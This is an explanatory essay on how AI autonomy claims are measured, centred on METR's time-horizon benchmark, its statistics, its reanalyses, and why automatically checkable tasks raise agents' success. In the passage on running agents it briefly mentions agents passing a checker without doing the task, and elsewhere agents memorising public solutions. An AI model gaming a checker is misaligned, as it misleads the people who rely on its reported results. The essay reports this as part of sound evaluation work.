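# Narrow and broad claims about AI autonomy: what success on low-context, automatically checkable tasks shows

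## What a narrow claim about AI autonomy says

Claims about AI autonomy concern how much work an AI system can finish without a person's help. Companies use them to decide what to delegate, and forecasters use them to estimate when AI might take over AI research. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a system works alone on a self-contained computer task and a program grades the result. On such tests, the best systems now finish software work that takes skilled people a day or more. Researchers disagree about how far those results apply to other work, and part of the disagreement is about wording.

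A narrow claim about AI success specifies the class of tasks, how success was judged and the test conditions. A broad claim, such as "AI can do a month of human work," omits these details and describes what AI can do in general. Both are often based on the same experiment.

### From model to autonomous success

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run another program by itself, so engineers surround it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out, and the output goes back to the model as new input. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The usual tool for software work is a terminal, which accepts typed commands and returns text.

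Suppose an agent has to repair a program that calculates delivery dates. It gets a folder of code, a short instruction and forty tests, each pairing an input with the right answer. It runs the tests and three fail, all involving the end of February. It opens the file that handles leap years, changes a line and reruns the tests. One still fails, so it changes another line, and it stops when all forty pass. A separate program, the checker, then reruns the tests, perhaps with a few the agent never saw, and records a pass. The run is an autonomous success if no person stepped in between the instruction and the accepted result.

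This task is automatically checkable because a program can grade the result. It is also low-context, meaning that a skilled newcomer could start at once with only the folder and the instruction. Much paid work is neither automatically checkable nor low-context.

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers give to many systems to count how often each succeeds. The central one for this subject comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and timed people on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs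 thirty times faster.

"Without human help" is an imprecise condition. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes running agents in early 2026 on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. The agents produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. Greenblatt first spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, which can fairly count as part of the instructions. But Greenblatt also had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to keep going, which counts as help during the runs. On a strict reading, the runs were nearly autonomous, and a careful claim about them would mention the nudges.

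### The parts of the claim

A full claim about autonomy has this general form:

System S, with resources R, completes tasks of class C and length L at rate p without human help, as judged by J.

The table fills in the form for OpenAI's o3, the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested. The resources entry follows METR's general account of its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

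| Part | Meaning | Value for o3 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S | the system | o3 inside a scaffold |
| R | tools, time and computing budget | the scaffold's tools, up to a limit on time and on text processed |
| C | the class of tasks | self-contained software and research-engineering tasks |
| L | the length of the tasks | about 110 minutes for a skilled person new to the task |
| p | the success rate | 50% |
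| J | the judge | a program's score, with a pass mark based on human performance |

L, the term readers most often misunderstand, is the time people need for the task, used as a measure of difficulty. An agent that succeeds usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour result does not mean the agent worked for two hours. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts its chance of success at a stated rate. The 50% time horizon for o3 was about 110 minutes.

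The form should include resources because more attempts, more computing or a better scaffold can turn failure into success with the same model. In estimating what agents can do on very large tasks, Greenblatt assumes a budget for computing and experiments of roughly what a human would cost for the same work. The claim would be different with a hundredth of that budget, or a hundred times as much. The form should also include the judge, because whether the same finished code counts as done can depend on whether a test suite or an experienced engineer checks it.

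A broad claim drops C, R and J. The headline of Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article about METR's results of November 2026, is typical. It keeps a length (a week) and a vague system ("AI"), but it widens the class to "human work," omits the resources and the judge, and uses "can" in place of a success rate. The second half of the headline partly restores C by adding that AI still fails at judgment.

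### Scope against strength

A narrow claim covers only some kinds of task because agents do much better on some kinds than on others of the same length. A claim that covered all of them would have to average over that difference.

Write p_C(L) for the success rate on tasks of class C that take people time L. If C is a mixture of two kinds, A and B, and a share w of the tasks at that length belongs to A, then

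p_C(L) = w · p_A(L) + (1 − w) · p_B(L).

An agent's success rate on a mixture of tasks always lies between its rates on the parts. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ten-hour tasks of kind A and 20% of those of kind B, and the benchmark holds equal numbers of each. Its rate on all the ten-hour tasks is then 50%, and all three figures come from the same runs. Since success falls as tasks get longer, the 50% time horizon of the mixture also lies between those of A and B. Anyone who restricts the claim to A can therefore state a higher p at the same length, or a larger L at the same rate.

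The differences in practice are far larger than in this example. Greenblatt's estimate concerns software tasks that need few new ideas and that the agent can check quickly and cheaply while it works. Greenblatt put the 50% time horizon of public models on these tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, around 20 times longer than on METR's benchmark, and thought that a ratio well above 100 was plausible. Greenblatt had earlier expected a ratio of about 4. The ratio is uncertain because it is one researcher's judgment from a handful of large projects, some undisclosed. But misjudging a few projects would not easily produce a gap of that size.

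Widening the class of tasks shortens the time horizon. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a recent model from Anthropic, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Work inside AI companies falls somewhere in between. Greenblatt guessed that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated much larger ratios from data that OpenAI and Google released later in the year. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index of other test scores, which may explain some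 of the difference between the two estimates.

A narrow claim can also cover shorter tasks in the same class at a higher success rate. In the 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the horizon by a factor of 4 to 6.

A claim can be too narrow. If C shrinks to "the tasks this agent has already completed," p rises to 100% and the claim is worthless. The class has to be defined by features one can recognize before the agent runs, such as whether a test suite exists or whether the work needs a screen. Greenblatt's class mostly meets this requirement, though after a failure people could still argue about whether the task "needs few new ideas."

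The tasks in the sample also limit C. METR's researchers did not choose them at random from all the work people do. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, says they emphasized software partly because the dangers that most concern METR involve software, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers also concentrate on these fields, and a program can verify the output, which it could hardly do for a short story. Rein accepts that this choice may overstate what AI can do elsewhere. All 170 tasks in the paper have automatic scoring, none involves dealing with another autonomous agent, and very few penalize a single mistake. Success on them is direct evidence about other tasks with those features. Extending it to a negotiation or a hospital ward requires a further argument for why the skill should transfer, and preferably a measurement.

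Even within this class of tasks, the sample can be small. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that determined the scores of the leading models at the time. It warns against drawing conclusions from so few tasks about national competition or the arrival of human-level AI.

### One result, two sentences

Early in 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the exact number literally, because the benchmark had few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. Someone might base the following two sentences on that estimate.

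Broad: "AI can do twelve hours of human work on its own."

One narrow claim is that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, with the tools and limits METR gave it, completes about half of self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled newcomer around 12 hours (plausibly 5 to 66 hours), when a program grades the work.

One ordinary counterexample is enough to refute the broad claim if it is taken literally, such as an agent failing to complete a morning's work filling in forms on a screen. In conversation, such an example rarely refutes the claim, because a defender can reply that forms were not the kind of work in question. Each such reply restores a qualifier that the claim left out, and after three or four of them the two sides are discussing the narrow claim.

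One can say in advance what would count against the narrow claim. The agent might complete only a tenth of fresh tasks of the same kind. Timing more people could show that skilled newcomers need three hours where METR had assumed twelve, which would lower L without changing p. Or the agent might have seen the answers during training. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, checked 35 of the task families in METR's original benchmark and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions. If the agent had memorized answers, the recorded passes would still be accurate, but they would not be good evidence of how it would do on new tasks of the same kind.

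Other findings would not contradict the narrow claim, because it covers only self-contained tasks checked by a program. If the maintainers of a large project reject most of the agent's code, or if the agent is very bad at a job that depends on knowing the customers, that contradicts only what a reader may have inferred from the claim.

### How the discussion developed

METR published its result in March 2025 in a paper first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A later version inserts the word "Software" before "Tasks," which is a small correction to C. The paper's main finding was that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It forecast that, if the results generalized to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. It also cautioned that a time horizon is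 always relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and context of the people timed. The opening summary of METR's accompanying announcement, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), kept the word "software" but left out the condition.

The chart then circulated without its accompanying text. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that optimists took the chart as proof that machines with most human skills were close, people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives changed strategy because they thought AI might replace whole departments. METR had not measured any of these things. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) blames the chart's popularity, arguing that a measure loses precision when it becomes a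 meme. The first myth Thompson lists is that the chart tracks AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

Witkin's critique, which circulated widely in January 2026, went further, arguing that the benchmark supports almost no conclusion. Witkin objected partly to METR's public wording. In Witkin's view, METR had tested whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks, and had timed a few people from its own professional network on those tasks, so it should not have written about tasks that take "humans" days or weeks. A reader replied beneath the essay that the chart plainly provides some information, and that critics would do more good by writing down how far they expect the trend to generalize, so that someone could check. The complaint about wording seems right, but it applies to the broad claim, and a narrow claim can avoid much of it by specifying who was timed. The more serious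 charge is that errors in the human times distort the trend as well as the level. Whether they do depends on the details of measurement.

Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a note the same month. Kwa stood by the core results but thought that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. A 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. It is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none. METR had no tasks with back-and-forth between agent and human, so its data could not settle this. Kwa defended the long-run rate of growth on software and research tasks, and a straight extrapolation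 in which the horizon reached one month of work around 2030.

Models soon improved beyond what METR's existing tasks could reliably measure, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. On November 20 it released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that people had to grade. Models kept improving on the checkable tasks but remained weaker on work that called for judgment. That same week OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real assignments from its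 employees than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original collection, and people disagreed about how to interpret the gap.

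## How task length and success rate are measured

The length L and the success rate p in METR's claims come from a single procedure. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human times. Choices made at each step affect the final figure.

### Timing the people

METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR says they average about five years of relevant experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026).

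METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n durations together and taking the nth root. If three people need 1, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 7. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. It also suits the rest of the method, which works with ratios, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

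When nobody attempts a task, or too few people succeed at it, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate of how long it takes. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%.

Task length means the length of one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault and the worker has to remember what has already failed. This is why Kwa, in the January 2026 note for METR, describes the horizon as an amount of *serial* human labor.

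### Running the agent

METR first tries the new model on a small development set of tasks. Its staff use these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, such as a tool that the model cannot call properly. They then start six independent runs on each task in a larger test set.

Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have passed the checker without doing the task. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks and produces roughly a thousand pass-or-fail results.

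### From passes and fails to a horizon

Long tasks usually have lower pass rates than short ones. METR summarizes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 toward 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. The slope, b, sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, a computer searches for the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

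Some tasks are similar, such as several versions of one puzzle, and METR groups these into about 80 families. It divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the expression b(log₂ 16 − log₂ 3) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is 2.415, and b is therefore about 0.57. Each halving of the task length then multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The curve gives these values:

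| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 160 hours | 13% |

The invented slope is realistic, since METR's estimates for GPT-5 also give a b of about 0.57. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, METR put its horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong.

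Success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about one in eleven tasks that would take a person an hour, and would still complete about one in eight that would take a month of working time. One could therefore describe it as able to do month-long tasks or as unreliable on hour-long ones. The month figure extrapolates far beyond the data, however, because METR had no tasks that long when it published these curves.

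METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of its task families, tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

### What 50% means in practice

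A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and passed some runs on the remaining third.

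If each run were a fair coin toss, all six would agree about 3% of the time. GPT-5's six runs agreed on about two-thirds of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems and all task lengths, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs unanimous. The standard curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent.

Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of passing, six attempts would produce at least one pass on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, repeated attempts could not raise the share much above two-thirds, because the agent seems unable to do the remaining tasks. The pattern also means that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, and the horizon doesn't show which ones the AI will fail.

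The times in these figures are how long the tasks take humans. Agents that succeed usually finish sooner because they often write a program in one go, look up fewer things and type faster. METR does not publish agents' running times, which depend heavily on the company that hosts the model. Running for three days without achieving anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. In the example above, the curve reaches 99% at just under four minutes, about 256 times shorter than the 50% horizon. To check that figure, METR would need a great many tasks of a few minutes each, with reliable human times. It is hard to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 97% one in a small sample, because the difference is only about two failures per hundred runs. A single broken task in a set of a hundred would also keep a perfect agent from scoring above 99%.

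The curve is also least trustworthy at that end, because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and they do so more often than a logistic curve predicts. The four-minute figure therefore comes from the formula and is not a measurement. Because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, but it has not measured this.

### The task suites and their upper limit

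A horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite with a larger one, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The total rose from 170 to 228. The new suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a broader collection called HCAST, and 5 research-engineering tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

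The new suite has 31 tasks that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. The horizons of the best agents depend mainly on these longest tasks, which are the scarcest and the least accurately timed. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that one or two extra successes on the first suite could lengthen a horizon significantly.

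METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, which gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks matters:

| Model | First suite, 50% horizon | Time Horizon 1.1, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

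The models were the same in both columns. METR also changed the software that runs the tests but, based on its comparisons, attributes only a small part of the difference to that. GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% mostly because of the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs. The new values generally lie inside the old error bars, so those bars were about the right width.

The larger suite soon became too easy as well. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including a fair number that the agent fails. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Once an agent passes most of the long ones, many different curves fit its results almost equally well, and the upper error bar rises sharply, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. This is why METR warns about readings above 16 hours. An agent with a reading of 20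 hours may be no better than one with a reading of 15.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year and the task suite.

| Period and data | Doubling time (95% interval) |
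|---|---|
| From 2019, first suite | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| From 2023, first suite | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| From 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024, first suite | 109 days |
| From 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) |

Growth appears faster in the later periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. But over short periods, a few models can be enough to produce such differences. The new suite also made recent growth look faster by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for GPT-5.

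Newsroom America writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The trend METR published in March 2025 had a doubling time of seven months, and the four-month figure fits only the later part of the data. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies horizons by a little over 3, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies them by 10.

The last row of the table comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used longer tasks. Its interval excludes the old seven-month doubling time but is still wide. Horizons could be growing by a factor of anywhere from 5 to 50 a year.

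Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week. Faisal gives no success rate, but the figure is presumably a 50% horizon. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A work week is at the upper end of that forecast, although the comparison is inexact because the task suite is new.

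A naive extrapolation of METR's trend reaches a time horizon of 200 hours, or five work weeks, in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months each. The ends of the interval give dates from about April to November 2027. METR's *Notes* list a March 2026 tabletop exercise in which METR researchers acted as though they had AIs with horizons of about 200 hours. The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues unchanged and that the 40-hour starting point is right, and the second assumption is weaker.

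### Which results survive reanalysis

Several people reanalyzed METR's data in 2026. Their corrections change individual models' time horizons, some substantially, but the growth is still exponential in every reanalysis.

In METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry examined the choice of curve. METR had just fixed an error that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter, and Barry looked for other weak points, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. He found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It puts a strong agent's chance of success on a one-minute task close to 100%, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. Because there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

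Barry demonstrated the effect by counting every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This strictly improved the agent's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Better results should not shorten an agent's horizon, so the exact 12-hour figure deserves little trust. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

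The choice of tasks had a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry's explanation, that a few tasks can change the result substantially, seems sufficient. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at optimization problems, which make up the five public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization.

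The human times are also imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scores on a noisy exam include some lucky ones. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

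In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined a different problem with the human times. METR ignores failed attempts. If one person finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after ten, the recorded time is four hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, so this correction and Barry's partly cancel out. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

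Doubling times are stable because a constant proportional error in the human times doesn't affect them. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the line on METR's chart moves up without changing its slope. Even an error confined to the newest model has a limited effect. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 7.7 doublings. Cutting the last value by 35% removes only 0.6 of a doubling.

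An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler gives the plausible example that METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, though this can't be tested with the public data. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian questioned this straight-line assumption and replaced it with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, inferred from which AI systems passed it. This is item-response theory, the method exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together.

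The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new statistical models predicted results on held-out task families better than the older method on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AI systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results.

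They do not dispute the exponential growth. The method does not use release dates to fit the horizons, so the trend is not built in. They also plotted a measure of ability that does not directly use the conversion into human time, and after rescaling it matched METR's series almost exactly. This is good evidence that the chart tracks a real improvement on these tasks, even where its units in minutes are misleading.

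The growth rate is therefore the more reliable result, provided it is given as a range. On these software and research tasks, horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and probably every three to five months recently. When a single model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the estimate is commonly off by a factor of two in either direction. Barry thinks the choice of tasks contributes most to that uncertainty, more than the choice of curve.

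Nguyen and Fithian point out that the roughly straight relationship may not continue past 30 hours. If hundred-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for an AI than thirty-hour ones, horizons could jump with little underlying progress. If the longer tasks are much harder, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

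## Why automatic checking raises success

Nearly all the tasks behind METR's time horizons have a program that grades the result. Such programs also help agents succeed. Developers use them to train models before release, and agents can use them while working to find and fix mistakes. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says that an earlier, much lower estimate for easily checked software had not properly accounted for these two benefits.

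### Training against a checker

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner calls this a type of imitation, because it pushes the model toward recreating what people wrote. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and gets a reward that depends on the result.

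Suppose a model has to fix a broken program that comes with forty tests. It makes sixteen attempts, and three pass every test. The checker gives those three a reward of 1 and the others 0. The training software then adjusts the model to make the choices behind the three successes more likely and those behind the failures less likely. Developers can repeat this over many thousands of problems without anyone reading the code. Since an agent that reruns the tests before stopping will pass more often, training can also reinforce that habit.

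Grading is much harder for other parts of the job. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) contrast running an existing test suite with judging whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who has no full specification in mind. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the contrast seems right.

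Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* had already turned this into a general prediction in 2025. Wei starts from the fact that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can also make checking easier, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a program.

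According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The check's result should also closely track real quality and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly calls verifiability the feature that best predicts what the new methods can automate, because it determines how much an AI can practice.

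Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures: a general index of benchmark scores, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best-fitting curve had a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as that for other models. Epoch AI notes that these three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily verify answers and have deliberately trained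 their models, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A program can grade these problems too, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI's results fit Wei's prediction, but they can't show that models are improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade, because none of the four measures covers such work.

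In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that developers can train on anything a program can grade. A gradable benchmark will therefore tend to overstate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

A task can become easier to verify as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models on reproducing a published AI safety experiment and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker could barely have distinguished between them, and the task would have looked unsuitable for this kind of training. This is only one task with three attempts per model, but some work that now looks impossible to grade may become gradable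 as models improve.

### Checking during the work

An agent can also run a checker repeatedly during a task. In one example from *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in the proof language Coq and compile it.

1. The agent read the file, found two gaps in the proof and wrote a complete version.
2. It ran Coq's compiler, which works as a checker because it accepts only valid proofs.
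3. The compiler stopped at line 13 and printed two expressions that did not match.
4. The agent worked out from the message that it had used an assumption in the wrong direction. It replaced that step and left the rest alone.
5. It compiled the new version, saw no error, confirmed that the output file existed and stopped.

Luo and colleagues ran the official checker on the first version and confirmed that it failed. They then graded the first complete solutions from ten models on 89 terminal tasks in the same way. On average, 32% of the first solutions were correct, compared with 57% of the final ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 49% and 79%.

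The agents checked their work in over 99% of cases, although the scaffold did not tell them to. But the first round of checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of those. When an agent's checks found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only about half the time. GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its wrong solutions than the weakest model did (50% against 70%), probably because its remaining mistakes were harder to notice.

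The form of the feedback also matters. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop (2026)* compares different error messages in a text adventure game. Agents repaired their plans much better when the message gave the location of the error, the command they had used and the commands they could use instead than when it said only that a command was not allowed. Adding only the location was not enough.

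Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, used the same loop on a much larger job, a complete compiler for the C programming language. A short script restarted each agent whenever it stopped. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback, because an unsupervised agent will solve the wrong problem if the checker is wrong. The test program printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the model's limited working memory, and saved the details in a file. It wrote each error and its cause on a single line so that the agent could find them with a text search.

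Agents were worse at this in early 2025. After reading transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues wrote that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones but still seemed to struggle without a clear feedback loop.

### What repair does to long tasks

A small error rate is enough to ruin a long task if nothing corrects the errors. Suppose a task has N steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

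(1 − ε)^N,

a formula that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results? (2026)* derives for reasoning in steps. With 500 steps and a 2% error rate, it gives 0.98^500, or about 0.004%. The agent makes ten errors on average and almost never makes none.

Now suppose the agent finds and fixes a share r of its errors. An error remains after a given step with probability ε(1 − r), so the chance of success becomes

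(1 − ε(1 − r))^N.

If the agent fixes 99% of its errors, the remaining error rate is 0.02% per step, and the chance of success is 0.9998^500, or about 90%. The agent still makes about ten errors over the 500 steps, but on average only 0.1 remain uncorrected. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half.

| Share of errors fixed | Success on 500 steps | Steps at 50% success |
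|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 34 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 90% | 37% | about 350 |
| 99% | 90% | about 3,500 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 35,000 |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row. The tasks it can manage are about a hundred times longer in the fourth row than in the first, only because of better repair.

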